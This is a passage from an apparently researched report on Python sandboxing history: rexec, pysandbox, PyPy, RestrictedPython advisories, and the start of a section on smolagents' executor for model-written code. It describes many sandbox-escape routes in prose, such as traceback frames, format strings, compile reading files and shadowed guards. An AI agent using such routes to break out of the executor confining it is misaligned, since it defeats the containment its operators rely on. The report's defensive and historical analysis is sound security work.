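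Niemeyer made the best case for continuing, arguing that the problems he had seen came from major language changes, such as the merging of types and classes, and would become rare as Python matured. Niemeyer (2002) suggested keeping the restricted features in the interpreter while a separate project developed a secure environment around them. He also proposed putting a machine on the web for people to attack, with a hall of fame for those who succeeded. Van Rossum replied, "Every change is a potential security hole", and Niemeyer conceded that it was hard to predict which change would break rexec.

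The record up to 2003 supports Niemeyer on this point more than his concession suggests. The file constructor, the deceptive string, the writable classes and the Bastion escape all depended on the changes that began in Python 2.2. Deleting `__builtins__` did not, and Montanaro (2003), in *rexec.py unuseable*, understood that rexec was already broken in Python 2.0 and that later changes made it easier to exploit. But the developers described few of these older holes in detail. Van Rossum was also inconsistent about them. In May 2003 he told the PostgreSQL developers that they could always go back to Python 2.1.3, although Kuchling's release notes had said that this would make nobody safer.

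Van Rossum's claim was mainly a prediction, and later sandboxes give it some support. In 2016, Ribbens's sandbox failed because Python 3.5 had added an attribute for coroutines, a much smaller change than merging types and classes.

The main argument against the design is that restricted mode depended on checks in many parts of the interpreter, so anyone who added a type or changed how attributes worked had to remember them. Greg Ewing argued in December 2003 that security based on a flag that many operations must check is prone to leaks. Van Rossum agreed. He thought that giving code only selected builtins worked well, but that the serious holes were in the operations that behaved differently in restricted mode.

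His division is useful but makes the selected builtins look safer than they were. The deceptive string got past `r_open` itself because the supervisor's comparison ran a method that the untrusted code had defined. Even an `open` that checked its arguments perfectly would have returned a file object, and the untrusted code could reach the file type from that object.

Van Rossum knew of a design that put the checks in one place. The developers of Zope, a web application server written in Python, were writing wrappers in C that referred every attribute access to a security checker. Requesting an object's type returned another wrapper, which would have closed the route from a file to its constructor. Van Rossum thought this "quite safe", but said he was not a security expert. The checks had one exception, for the methods that turn an object into text, so Zope programmers had to keep secrets out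 of that text.

With more maintenance, rexec might have survived Python 2.2. The developers could have added the missing checks for new-style classes, although van Rossum told the PostgreSQL developers that a proper fix would require "serious rethinking" of everything in the new type system. They would then have had to check how every later change to the interpreter affected restricted code. Van Rossum didn't expect that it would ever be wise to call rexec safe, and he had already recommended that Niemeyer start a separate project because Python's development would not slow down for security. Volunteers were scarce, but the design also made the job much larger than fixing a list of bugs.

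In 2004 Kay Schluehr asked why the modules were "swiss cheese", so that people could learn from their flaws. Lundh (2004), in *rexec and bastion*, pointed him to the developers' threads of December 2002 and January 2003. Genellina (2007), in *recec & Bastion ?*, reported that Pedroni's example still worked after he removed the line that raised the error. As far as he knew, Python could not secure itself, and people needed an external mechanism such as a chroot jail.

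A month later Paul Miller offered five possible reasons why nobody had replaced the modules. Holden (2007), in *Bastion/rexec use cases?*, accepted three of them: that there were no valid uses, that a replacement would be difficult and liable to break as the language grew, and that van Rossum thought it was a bad idea. He rejected the other two, that nobody knew how to do it and that nobody cared. PL/Python and the emails to Kuchling are evidence that there were valid uses, and Stinner later attempted a replacement, pysandbox.

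## Hidden attributes: pysandbox and the claim that its design was broken

Pysandbox grew out of a contest. On 23 February 2009, Tav, the programmer who hoped to secure the interpreter with a six-line patch, sent Python's developers a module called `safelite.py` and challenged them to break it. (Stinner later gave the year as 2010.) Players could import one thing from the module, `FileReader`, which read files, and they won if they found a way to write a file.

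Tav wanted to show that Python could support the *object-capability model*, in which code can act only through objects it has been given. `FileReader` kept the real file object in a closure and handed out functions that read from it. To stop players from reaching the file object, `safelite.py` deleted the attributes that exposed it, using `ctypes`, a standard module that can change the interpreter's own memory. Rexec's restricted mode had only hidden such attributes from restricted code. Van Rossum saw an advantage in deletion because he remembered that Pedroni had beaten restricted mode by getting trusted code to call one of its own functions with the attacker's arguments. That trick fails if the attribute is gone for trusted code too. Tav's patch would only have forbidden the attributes to restricted code, so van Rossum expected it to make Pedroni's attack possible again.

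Stinner won the prize, a dinner, on the first day by using `reload`, a builtin that loads a module again. Mark Eichin and van Rossum used a variant of the string trick that had beaten rexec's `open` in 2002. Their string specified write access, but its comparison method returned true for `'r'`, the mode for reading. Stinner pointed out that converting the value to an ordinary string wouldn't help, because the attacker's type can also control the conversion. Tav's next version accepted only the exact built-in string type. A player named Farshid noticed that `FileReader` passed its real file object to the builtin `isinstance`. The module and the players shared one table of builtins, so Farshid replaced `isinstance` with a function that received the file.

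The other two attacks went through tracebacks. Paul Cannon used `compile`, a builtin that turns source text into a code object, to get the type of code objects. With that type, he built a code object from hand-written bytecode that picked up a traceback, which led to a frame that held the real `open`. Cannon suggested removing either `compile` or the link from tracebacks to frames. Van Rossum preferred to keep `compile`, which he thought "should be fine", and to stop code from building code objects directly. But Nick Coghlan, another of Python's developers, reached a traceback without hand-written bytecode by using a *context manager*, the object that manages a `with` block. Tav fixed this in version 8 and proposed that his patch also restrict four attributes of frames, including `f_globals`.

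On the second day, Stinner wrote in *Python jail* that the sandbox was broken. He blamed Tav's blocklist and suggested starting from an empty namespace and adding safe functions one at a time. Tav answered that each hole had been trivial to fix and that he had deliberately exposed as much as possible to test his list of attributes. He agreed that a real sandbox should use an allowlist. He saw the contest as a test of the object-capability model itself, which he said had been "proven to be foolproof", and thought the attacks had only exposed mistakes in setting it up.

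Tav could fairly say that nobody had refuted the model, but Greg Ewing doubted that anyone could apply it to Python with confidence. He explained that objects in the model start with no powers and the programmer adds them, whereas Python objects "come by default with a huge number of capabilities". The programmer must also be careful with every object that untrusted code passes back, as the deceptive string had shown. The contest supports Ewing's view, since capable programmers found five oversights in a module written to hide a single file object.

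### Two namespaces in one process

Stinner still thought Tav had found something interesting, and he published pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. He intended to put it into CPython once it was safe and stable. Coghlan was one of several people who had told Stinner that a sturdier replacement for rexec wouldn't work, and he said Stinner also wanted to prove them wrong. A chat bot on a French Python channel used pysandbox to run whatever code visitors typed, and most of them typed attacks.

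pysandbox keeps two namespaces in one process. The trusted one holds the host's own names and objects. Untrusted code runs in the other, which starts empty and receives builtins from an allowlist. By default, the code can't import a module, open a file or print. The host can enable features one by one, and each module's allowlist entry also lists the functions that scripts may use. The `time` feature, for example, leaves out `sleep`.

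When the host shares an object, pysandbox wraps it in a read-only proxy. In the project's README, *pysandbox*, Stinner gives the example of a list of three numbers. A script can print the list, but it gets an error if it tries to append a fourth.

Under pysandbox's blocklist, code may read any attribute except those Stinner marked as dangerous, such as a function's closure and globals, the list of a class's subclasses and the local variables of a frame. Like Tav, he removed these attributes from the dictionaries where Python's types keep them. Functions written in C can still read the same data directly from memory. Stinner later said that removing the attributes had been enough to protect "most" C functions.

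The allowlists limited *S*, the objects that code starts with, and the blocklist was supposed to keep host objects out of *R(S)*, the objects reachable from *S*. Stinner had criticised Tav for relying on a blocklist, but he then relied on one himself for the links between objects.

### What each fix took away

Stinner described the project's record in a message to Python's developers on 12 November 2013. The months in this table follow from the intervals he gave:

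| Date | Problem | Fix | What ordinary code lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Code could alter the table of builtins and so tamper with the sandbox's own functions | Block common ways to remove dictionary entries | `del d[key]` and `d.pop()`, on any dictionary |
| Soon afterwards | Code could still alter the table through the method that initialises a dictionary | Block that method | Direct calls to it, which classes that extend dictionaries often make |
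| About April 2011 | The timeout didn't stop long calculations inside C functions | Remove the timeout | Nothing, but the host lost its time limit |
| About April 2011 | A known bug let code crash the interpreter | Block the attribute that lists a class's parents, except on Python 2.5 | That attribute |
| About April 2011 | Code could read and change a function's default arguments, though Stinner knew of no escape this way | Block access to them | Inspecting default arguments |
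| Autumn 2013 | `compile` revealed the contents of files | Block `compile` by default | Compiling source text |
| Autumn 2013 | A traceback led to the host's frames | Block the links from tracebacks to frames, and from frames to their callers and globals | Debuggers and detailed error reports |

Stinner's first repair had to restrict every dictionary just to protect the one holding the builtins. For speed, CPython read builtins with code that worked only on a real dictionary, so he could not substitute a protected type. He later changed CPython 3.3 to accept other types for the builtins, and proposed adding `frozendict`, an immutable dictionary.

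Stinner (2012) defended that proposal in *Sandboxing Python* by comparing CPython to PHP, a web language with a poor reputation for security. People had to use PHP anyway, so others wrote a patch that made its crashes harder to exploit. He thought CPython deserved similar help, even if pysandbox was imperfect. The developers rejected `frozendict`. Pysandbox may eventually have allowed ordinary deletion again, since the README for a later version lists `del d[key]` as permitted. But Stinner's 2013 message still gives it as an example of a basic feature that the sandbox denied.

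Players in a security contest found both of the 2013 flaws in less than a day. One let an attacker use error messages to read a file line by line. When Python reports a syntax error, it tries to show the offending line and may read it from the file the code supposedly came from, and the caller of `compile` supplies that file's name. The other escape got its traceback from a context manager.

In February 2009, Coghlan had used a context manager to attack Tav's sandbox, and Tav had responded by adding `f_globals` to his blocklist. Stinner took part in that discussion, but pysandbox left both the traceback link and `f_globals` open until 2013, so its blocklist was incomplete even against a published attack.

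The `compile` flaw is harder to blame on poor record-keeping. In 2009 Stinner had wanted to remove `compile` because it helped attackers create bytecode. Pysandbox blocked the creation of arbitrary bytecode and left `compile` available, which dealt with the known danger but not with another one in the same function.

After these attacks, Stinner began moving untrusted code into a separate process. He mainly wanted to keep a crash from bringing down the whole application, but this also made limits easier to enforce. According to the README, the new version stopped a script after five seconds or 200 megabytes of memory and did not let it start other processes. He gave up on the project soon afterwards. The README now has a banner with the label "BROKEN BY DESIGN" for pysandbox and advice to run Python inside a sandbox instead of building a sandbox inside Python.

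### Was the design at fault?

Stinner based that verdict on four claims: all of CPython is in the trusted computing base, unrelated features can give indirect access to the file system, one flaw is enough for an escape, and the protections needed to prevent escapes make the sandbox useless in practice.

The size of CPython played little part in pysandbox's failures. Stinner's figure of 126,000 lines covers the C code where an attacker might find a bug, but the escapes he describes used features that worked as intended. Python is supposed to show the line with a syntax error, and a context manager is supposed to receive a traceback. The only memory fault in his account crashed the interpreter. D'Aprano's 2016 objection also applies, since confined code cannot call arbitrary lines of C.

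Still, the amount of code matters for attacks that nobody had tried yet. Coghlan wrote in 2013 that CPython was "still a long way" from being safe against crashes by ordinary Python code, and that people should treat each such crash as a vulnerability. His warning applies to any sandbox that lets untrusted code run in CPython, however well it hides attributes. But size alone can't justify moving the barrier outside CPython, because an operating system kernel is large too. In 2011 Stinner admitted that he didn't understand exactly why a design with a separate trusted process would be safer, since a flaw in that process would also give an attacker full control. He guessed that it needed less code.

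The claim about indirect access is the best supported of the four. The purpose of `compile` doesn't suggest that it can read files, and in 2009 van Rossum saw no harm in calling it. In 2016 Stinner gave Python's warnings as another example, since they open source files to show a line of code, and said that such features had "killed the pysandbox project". A reviewer therefore can't approve a function based on its purpose alone.

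But Stinner went further and called the `compile` flaw "the proof" that nobody can put a sandbox in CPython. The flaw doesn't prove that, because blocking `compile` closed this route, and a language without `compile` could still be useful. It does show that an allowlist is only as safe as the review of each entry, and that Python's functions are unusually hard to review.

One flaw can be enough to defeat any barrier with nothing behind it, not just pysandbox. According to Coghlan, people who secure operating systems, virtual machines and containers assume that attackers will eventually get through, and make sure they then meet another barrier. The host's own objects, files and secrets were directly behind pysandbox's original barrier. A host could have put operating-system limits around the whole process, but pysandbox would then have been only what Coghlan called a first line of defence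 against "basic, naive attacks". The flaws also differed in severity, since the `compile` flaw let attackers read files while the traceback gave them the host's objects.

The evidence that a safe pysandbox would be useless is more mixed. Stinner wrote that it was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`, and that users couldn't switch off individual protections without making it unsafe. Losing `del` is a serious limitation for anybody who wants to run ordinary programs. But some of his complaints are about the separate process. pysandbox had to send objects to it as bytes, and a developer who follows his advice to isolate Python from outside still has to do this.

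Google's App Engine, a service that runs other people's web applications, is a better comparison. When Stinner tried its sandbox in 2011, he found it "secure *and* powerful", with nearly every module available except `ctypes`. Google didn't have to remove much of the language because the barrier was between the Python process and the Linux kernel. This supports Stinner's preference for external isolation, but it doesn't rule out demand for a smaller language. Several companies had asked him about using pysandbox in production, and Christian Tismer was about to do so until he saw its flaws.

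The four claims make a strong case against a sandbox that gives untrusted code most of CPython, hides selected attributes and keeps valuable things in the same process. They do not rule out every smaller language, or the use of an in-language sandbox as an extra layer of protection.

### Language, implementation or platform?

In the discussion of Stinner's message, Glenn Linderman asked whether the language or its implementation was to blame. Another implementation might help if the current one was at fault, but a problem with the language itself would require a new language or a restricted subset of Python.

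Pysandbox had trouble with both the CPython implementation and the Python language. CPython required a real dictionary, but this was an implementation detail that Stinner was able to change. The crashes were also faults in CPython. But the links from functions to globals and from tracebacks to frames are part of Python as programmers know it, and debuggers on any other implementation would need them too. Christian Heimes, another core developer, thought that a limited and well-defined subset "may do the trick". He wanted anyone attempting this to start with a threat model and ask whether the confined code needed frames or `compile`.

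Josiah Carlson compared removing features from a working Python to whack-a-mole. He advised Stinner to define what was safe and expose only that, and predicted that anyone who did so would more or less end up writing a new Python runtime. He suggested using JavaScript instead, since compilers from Python to JavaScript already existed. Pydantic's Monty roughly follows the course Carlson predicted.

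Coghlan said that the only sandboxes he "even remotely" trusted were the platform mechanisms underneath commercial hosting services, such as SELinux, which enforces access rules in the Linux kernel. Even Lua, a much smaller language that programmers often embed in other software, was hard to secure inside the host program's process. According to Coghlan, Python's developers had long told anyone who asked to use a separate process and the operating system's restrictions.

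He acknowledged that this answer wasn't portable. Van Rossum replied, "Honestly, I don't believe in portable security." He gave no argument for this, and it doesn't much help a library author who supports three operating systems, but he was rejecting one of the main reasons for wanting an in-language sandbox. He also called Stinner's admission of defeat courageous and said that negative results "need to be published".

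Microsoft has since had the same difficulty sandboxing Python. *Sandboxing Python with Win32 App Isolation* (2024) attributes this to CPython's flexibility and uses a Windows feature to isolate the application instead.

### The 2016 challenge as a second test

Ribbens knew about pysandbox when he wrote the sandbox that he invited Python's developers to break in 2016. His design avoided one of pysandbox's weaknesses by checking code before running it, whereas pysandbox changed Python's types for the whole process and then ran whatever code it received. Ribbens believed none of the attacks on pysandbox would work on his sandbox. Stinner thought the two projects were very similar, because both mixed an allowlist of builtins with a blocklist of attributes.

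Ribbens also set a demanding standard for failure, which required an attacker to find either an escape that a small patch couldn't fix or so many escapes that patching them all would be unworkable. The escapes through `exec`, coroutine frames and a library function did not meet this standard individually, since he fixed each one quickly. Maciej Fijalkowski, a PyPy developer who had once tried to talk Stinner out of writing pysandbox, objected to the standard. He argued that a sandbox has to withstand people who spend more than five minutes on it and who "are not on this list".

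Imports caused much of the trouble. Ribbens had given scripts a modified version of the `datetime` class so that they couldn't alter the one the host used. Kościelnicki found the original in the modified class's list of ancestors. Ribbens explained that a script could then "lie" to the host "about what day it is", and changed his class to return an empty list. By the fourth day he had cut the allowlist from 24 modules to four: `cmath`, `datetime`, `math` and `re`. Angelico suspected that `re` would have to go too, because it keeps a cache of search patterns that the host also uses. Ribbens said he regretted adding imports at all.

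He now thought only that `eval` and `exec` could be safe if the host supplied few or no builtins and blocked names that began with an underscore or `f_`. Stinner answered that the exploits in the discussion had shown otherwise, but his own exploit needed imported modules, and Ribbens had already fixed the two earlier ones. Nobody in the discussion broke the reduced version, but that is weak evidence of its safety, because a few volunteers had looked at it for only four days.

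The experiment therefore confirms part of Stinner's verdict. Static checks didn't prevent allowed library code from reading forbidden attributes, and the sandbox became safer mainly as Ribbens removed features. The experiment didn't settle whether the remaining language was secure. In his README, Ribbens told people not to use the code "for any purpose in the real world". He said the most he might trust was a restricted Python running inside an operating-system sandbox.

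### Checking operations instead of names

Two years later, Dower (2018) wrote in *PEP 578*, a proposal accepted for Python 3.8, that "each past attempt" to sandbox CPython "has failed". He explained that a sandbox has to block untrusted code from using functions that Python itself needs. For example, Python cannot import modules from source files if the ability to compile strings is removed altogether, but if that ability remains anywhere, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

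Dower's proposal added *audit hooks*, functions that Python calls before certain operations, such as opening a file, importing a module or connecting to the network. A hook can record the operation, stop it by raising an exception, or end the process. Dower wanted hooks mainly for logging, so that administrators could see what a Python program was doing, but he noted that they made "some level of sandboxing" possible.

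Audit hooks seem to avoid the problem of reachability. A blocklist is meant to keep untrusted code from reaching `open`, while a hook can block the call after the code has found it, whether through a traceback, a subclass or a library function, as long as the developers put an audit event at the operation itself.

The organisers of a security contest tried this, and Stinner (2021) reported that several problems had reached Python's security team as a result. He complained that the organisers had misunderstood the proposal and that Python's documentation didn't explain its limits well. In November 2022, Python's developers added a warning that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" a hook installed from Python (Python, *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*). C code must install a security-sensitive hook before the interpreter starts, and the host must also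 remove modules such as `ctypes` that can change arbitrary memory. The hook runs in the same process as the code it restricts, so code that can write to that process's memory can disable it.

### PyPy's two processes

PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, has a sandbox that doesn't hide frames or delete attributes. Untrusted code can inspect everything in its own process, but this process has no way to open a file or a network connection. A second process, the *controller*, does these things on its behalf if the host allows them. If a script opens `notes.txt`, the request goes like this:

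1. The script calls `open` as usual.
2. At the point where PyPy would normally ask the operating system for the file, a small piece of code called a *stub* writes the request to the process's output and waits.
3. The controller, an ordinary Python program, reads the request. It can refuse, or look up the path in a directory tree that it has made up.
4. The controller sends back a number to stand for the file. The script uses this number for later reads, each of which also goes through the controller.

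According to PyPy, the number doesn't have to correspond to a real open file. A controller could show the script a folder with a single text file and keep the text in memory, so the script never touches the disk. It can also limit the script's memory and running time.

PyPy's developers wrote its interpreter in RPython, a restricted form of Python that a program called a translator turns into C. When somebody builds the sandboxed version, the translator automatically replaces every call to an outside function with a stub. This includes any new operating system call a developer adds, whereas in rexec a developer who forgot a check left a hole. Fijalkowski estimated that a reviewer would have to examine only "a couple pages of code".

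This limits what an attacker can gain from introspection. The script can follow a traceback to every frame in its process, but the host's frames are in the controller. It can reach the builtin `open`, but `open` only sends a request. *R(S)* can include every object in the sandboxed process and still contain no function that opens a real file.

The translator and the controller still have to be correct. PyPy's developers say the C code they generate can't crash the way CPython does, provided their code generators contain no errors, and the sandboxed version adds checks on memory access. A carelessly written controller could also grant a request it should refuse. Coghlan called the approach "exactly the kind of paranoid defence-in-depth" that untrusted code requires, and recommended adding operating-system restrictions in case someone found a flaw in it.

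D'Aprano defended Ribbens in 2016 by saying that PyPy's developers would never have built their sandbox if they had believed that nobody can sandbox Python. But PyPy's sandbox doesn't contradict Stinner's verdict on pysandbox. Its documentation distinguishes the design from restrictions on the language and refers readers to pysandbox for the reason. The sandbox does weaken van Rossum's dismissal of portable security, since it needs no special operating system feature, but its design prevents the host from sharing objects directly with the script.

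PyPy's sandbox was never finished. Its developers described the interpreter as secure but called the library for controlling it "experimental and unpolished". Most built-in modules were unavailable, and an unsupported operation could end the script's process. In 2013 Fijalkowski said that other versions of the idea were possible but nobody seemed interested in pursuing them. As of June 2026, the sandbox's documentation begins with a warning that it describes an "old, unmaintained version", tested with Python 2. For a replacement, it points to unfinished development branches and a message from August 2019.

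## Rewriting code before it runs: RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython is the best example of an in-language Python sandbox that has not been abandoned. It comes from Zope, whose users can write scripts and page templates in a web browser for the server to run. The change log in PyPI's *RestrictedPython*, its page on Python's public package index, runs from a version that shipped with Zope in November 2004 to version 8.3 in June 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *restrictedpython* lists more than 1.5 million downloads in a single month.

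RestrictedPython's developers describe it as a tool that helps to define a trusted environment for untrusted code, and warn that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment". In Debian's *policy.rst*, a copy of their guide for host developers, they add that it "only provides the raw material for restricted execution". The host's developer has to write the rules needed to make a sandbox, and should also protect the server by separate means.

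The developers compare their subset of Python to the Ravenscar profile, a subset of Ada for critical real-time software. The comparison suits a tool for preventing mistakes better than a security boundary, because Ravenscar helps careful programmers avoid constructs that are hard to analyse, whereas someone writing a restricted script may be looking for gaps in the restrictions.

### From source text to guarded code

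The host passes the untrusted source to `compile_restricted`, a replacement for Python's `compile`. From there, RestrictedPython and the host divide the work:

1. RestrictedPython parses the source into a syntax tree.
2. It rejects the program if the tree contains forbidden syntax or a name that begins with an underscore.
3. It replaces sensitive operations in the tree with calls to *guard functions*, which decide whether to allow each operation while the program runs.
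4. It compiles the altered tree into ordinary bytecode.
5. The host runs the bytecode with `exec`, supplying the guards and a limited set of builtins.

Suppose a script for the invoice company contains this line, which takes the first entry from an invoice:

`first = invoice.lines[0]`

None of the names begins with an underscore, so the line passes the second step. RestrictedPython then replaces the attribute access with a call to `_getattr_` and the item access with a call to `_getitem_`. The result is equivalent to this:

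`first = _getitem_(_getattr_(invoice, "lines"), 0)`

When the line runs, `_getattr_` receives the actual invoice and the string `"lines"`. It can return the list, return a restricted stand-in, or raise an error. If it returns something, `_getitem_` makes a similar decision about item 0. Other operations work in much the same way:

| Operation | What the script contains | What Python runs |
|---|---|---|
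| Reading an attribute | `invoice.date` | `_getattr_(invoice, "date")` |
| Looping | `for line in lines:` | `for line in _getiter_(lines):` |
| Changing an attribute | `invoice.paid = True` | `_write_(invoice).paid = True` |

In the last row, `_write_` returns either the invoice or a wrapper that controls changes to it.

The ban on underscores blocks scripts from many of Python's internal links and also protects the guards. If a script could define its own `_getattr_`, the rewritten code would call that function instead of the host's. The project's tests include a script that tries to assign to the similar name `_getattr`, and RestrictedPython does not compile it. Another rule rejects attributes ending in `__roles__`, which Zope uses for permissions.

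### Who writes the rules

Pysandbox removed dangerous attributes from Python's own types, so the host program lost them too. RestrictedPython rewrites only the untrusted program, which keeps the host's debugger working. Its guards receive the actual object and the final attribute name, so the host can allow `save` on one kind of object and forbid it on another.

This flexibility leaves the host's developer with a lot to get right. A missing guard causes an error in any script that needs it, which is a safe default. But a developer can make the error go away by supplying Python's ordinary `getattr` as the guard, which removes the protection. RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* suggests `default_guarded_getiter` for loops, which it calls "unguarded" despite the name, and `safer_getattr` as a starting point for attributes. The detailed description of the guards in RestrictedPython's policy guide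 is still marked "todo".

In Zope, RestrictedPython supplies the subset of the language and a separate package, AccessControl, defines the security policy, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Remote Code Execution via Script (Python) objects under Python 3*. A host can also use the underscore rule to block access to its own functions. django-moo's developers, whose server can be programmed by its users, gave some dangerous helper functions names that begin with an underscore so that the attribute guard would refuse them, according to the project's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference*.

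Guards check only the operations that RestrictedPython has rewritten. When a script calls a library function, the library's code runs unchanged and uses Python's ordinary attribute access. Rexec's restricted mode had a similar weakness.

### Six published advisories

Debian's *Information on source package restrictedpython* lists six flaws with numbers in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. All six date from July 2023 or later.

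| Published | Number | What RestrictedPython missed | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CVE-2023-37271 | Generators lead to frames | Before 5.3, and 6.0 | 5.3 and 6.1 |
| August 2023 | CVE-2023-41039 | String formatting reads attributes without the guards | All versions known at the time | 5.4 and 6.2 |
| September 2024 | CVE-2024-47532 | An attribute error links to the object involved | Before 7.3 | 7.3 |
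| January 2025 | CVE-2025-22153 | CPython mishandles `except*`, a way of catching several errors together | 6.0 to 7.4, on Python 3.11 or later before 3.13.2 | 8.0 removes `except*` |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-55830 | One kind of function parameter can take a guard's name | Before 8.3 | 8.3 checks those names |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-76825 | `string.Formatter` reads attributes without the guards | Before 8.4, if the host exposes it | 8.4 |

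The oldest entry, *CVE-2023-37271 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how a script could get the current frame from a generator and follow the calls back into the host. The general rule didn't cover the generator attribute that leads to the frame, because its name doesn't start with an underscore. Ribbens had blocked the same attribute by name in his 2016 sandbox, seven years before RestrictedPython's developers did.

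The next flaw confirms Stinner's 2016 concern about format strings. NVD's *CVE-2023-41039 Detail* warns of "critical information disclosure", because anyone who controls a format string can follow attributes and items from the objects already available to them and read whatever they reach. Zope's developers had already replaced the `format` method with a safe version and denied access to `string.Formatter`, a class that also formats strings. But they had overlooked a related method, `format_map`, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2075* (2026).

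`string.Formatter` caused another security problem in September 2026. GCVE's *Restrictedpython* reports that its methods could give a script live objects rather than just text, including function globals and builtins, and from there access to files. The flaw affected only hosts that had made the class or the `string` module available. django-moo's developers removed `string` from their allowed modules for the same reason, after finding that it exposed their whole database layer.

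The 2024 flaw also involved `string`. In Python 3.10 and later, the exception raised by a failed attribute lookup can carry a reference to the object being searched. NVD's *CVE-2024-47532 Detail* explains that a script could use this reference and the `string` module to get at protected information. A host could avoid the problem by withholding `string`, but RestrictedPython's own optional builtins included it, alongside `math` and `random`. A developer could easily assume that a text-handling module was harmless.

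CVE-2025-22153 had a different cause, which NVD's *CVE-2025-22153 Detail* (2025) identifies as a *type confusion* bug in CPython, where the interpreter treats an object as if it belonged to another type. RestrictedPython's guards can't protect a host from errors in the interpreter, so this bug is the example that Stinner's argument about the size of CPython had lacked. RestrictedPython's maintainers wrote in OSV's *GHSA-gmj9-h825-chq2* (2025) that Python's developers should fix the bug. In the meantime, the maintainers removed support for `except*`, which they had allowed since November 2022 but now thought restricted scripts probably didn't need.

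The July 2026 flaw let scripts replace the guards. Python 3.8 had introduced *positional-only parameters*, which callers can fill only by position. RestrictedPython checked the names of every other kind of parameter but not these, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55830 Detail* (2026). A script could therefore give such a parameter the name of a guard, and inside that function the rewritten code could call the script's own function instead of the host's guard. How much an attacker gained depended on the host. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) gives the example of an application that also handles the script's objects unsafely with pickle, where the attack could lead to arbitrary code execution.

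Rejecting unfamiliar kinds of syntax-tree node would not have prevented this, because Python 3.8 added the new parameters as a field of a node that RestrictedPython already allowed. The developers had dealt with similar problems before. In 2010 they began checking names that a script assigns through `from x import y`, and in 2019 they banned importing all of a module's names at once, since this could overwrite protected builtins. Python has many ways to give a value a name, and failing to check one of them is enough to let a script overwrite the guards.

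Two of the six flaws came from new syntax, namely `except*` and positional-only parameters. Two others came from library functions that look up attributes themselves. The 2024 flaw combined the `string` module with a link that Python had recently added to exceptions. The generator flaw used a link that had existed for years.

The count leaves out a "potential breakout capability" in `safer_getattr`, which version 7.2 fixed and for which PyPI lists no CVE number. It also leaves out faults in a host's own policy, such as AccessControl's omission of `format_map`.

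### A comparison with asteval

Asteval, a small Python library for evaluating mathematical expressions, walks the syntax tree and carries out each operation itself instead of handing compiled code to CPython. The source code in Snyk's *How to use the asteval.astutils.UNSAFE_ATTRS function in asteval* shows that when an expression accesses an attribute, asteval compares the name with a blocklist and, if the name isn't there, calls Python's `getattr`. Like RestrictedPython, it checks the access at run time, but the library's author has already chosen the rule.

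Asteval also had a formatting flaw, CVE-2025-24359. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) describes how asteval's handling of formatted values let an attacker run arbitrary Python code in the host application. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Asteval package* describes another flaw, in which asteval caught ordinary errors but not the special exceptions that Python uses to end a program, so an expression could shut down its host. Asteval executes every node itself, which gave its author control over each step, but each step still had to be implemented correctly.

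### Why RestrictedPython has lasted

Most of RestrictedPython's users have probably never faced a determined attacker. When Zope's developers released security fixes for RestrictedPython and AccessControl in Zope 4.8.9 and 5.8.4, they called the risk "limited" because normally only administrator-level users may edit the affected scripts and templates. NVD likewise describes sites that let untrusted users do this as "likely to be extremely rare". Collective Ambidexterity's *About RestrictedPython*, a guide for Plone, a content management system that runs on Zope, is mainly about preventing mistakes by people who script a site, such as tying up the server with a slow network request or exposing a file of password hashes. RestrictedPython can stay useful for that purpose for decades.

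The scarcity of reports before 2023 is therefore weak evidence of safety. The formatting flaw affected every version known when it was reported, so it existed during some of the years with few reports. The six reports since then are probably due both to more people looking for flaws and to Python's growth. Download figures can't separate these causes, because they include copies that only run an administrator's scripts.

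A narrow policy has also helped. The Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* suggests RestrictedPython when the untrusted code has a strictly defined job, and the advisories support this. A host that never exposed `string` or its formatter avoided the September 2026 flaw. In principle, a guard that allowed only listed attributes on each type could also have refused access to the generator's frame, the formatting methods and the link from an attribute error. This is the allowlist that D'Aprano argued for in 2016, and RestrictedPython lets a host install it. It would not have stopped the `except*` bug, which was in the interpreter, or the parameter flaw, which let code replace the guard.

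The maintainers have also been careful. They allowed the `...` statement in May 2019, withdrew it that September because its security implications weren't clear, and allowed it again only in 2026. They reviewed the changes in Python 3.9 and 3.10 before supporting those versions. When they let people install RestrictedPython with Python 3.15, they warned that nobody had yet done a security audit. But patches only protect hosts that install them. Debian bookworm still has a beta of version 4.0, which is vulnerable to five of the six flaws, and Ubuntu didn't announce its fixes for the 2023 flaws until March 2025, in *USN-7355-1* (2025).

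Every version of RestrictedPython before 8.3 had the parameter flaw, so hosts running Python 3.8 or later were exposed to it for years, even if their administrators installed every update promptly. Anyone who found the flaw in that time could have bypassed the guards.

RestrictedPython's design still deserves some credit for its survival. Its maintainers could usually repair a flaw by adding a check or removing a little-used feature. They didn't have to take anything away from the host, whereas Stinner did with pysandbox. That makes RestrictedPython easier to maintain, but its record doesn't show that it can withstand skilled attackers, and its developers don't claim that it can.

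## Interpreting code step by step: the local executor in smolagents

smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library, runs model-written code with its own evaluator, `LocalPythonExecutor`. The evaluator parses the code into a syntax tree, visits the nodes one at a time and carries out each operation itself, as asteval does for mathematical expressions. RestrictedPython rewrites a program and then lets CPython run it, whereas in smolagents CPython runs the evaluator and never compiles the model's program into bytecode. According to Hugging Face, agents that write code used this executor by default in version 1.13.

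Writing an evaluator gives the developers control over the whole language. The executor raises an error when a program uses an operation they haven't implemented, so new Python syntax stays unavailable until somebody adds it. RestrictedPython's checks overlooked positional-only parameters, but CPython still acted on them. An evaluator avoids this problem because no second interpreter acts on the parts of the syntax tree that its developers forget.

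### One program from start to finish

Suppose the agent at the invoice company writes this program, which adds up three invoices, adds 10 per cent tax and rounds up:

```python
import math
invoices = [120, 80, 45]
total = 0
while invoices:
    total += invoices.pop()
print(math.ceil(total * 1.1))
```

Each pass through the loop removes the last invoice from the list and adds it to the total. The loop ends when the list is empty, and the program prints 270. A 2026 version of the executor handles it like this:

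| Part of the program | What the executor does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text | Parses it into a syntax tree | Whether the text is valid Python |
| `import math` | Loads Python's `math` module | Whether `math` is on the import allowlist |
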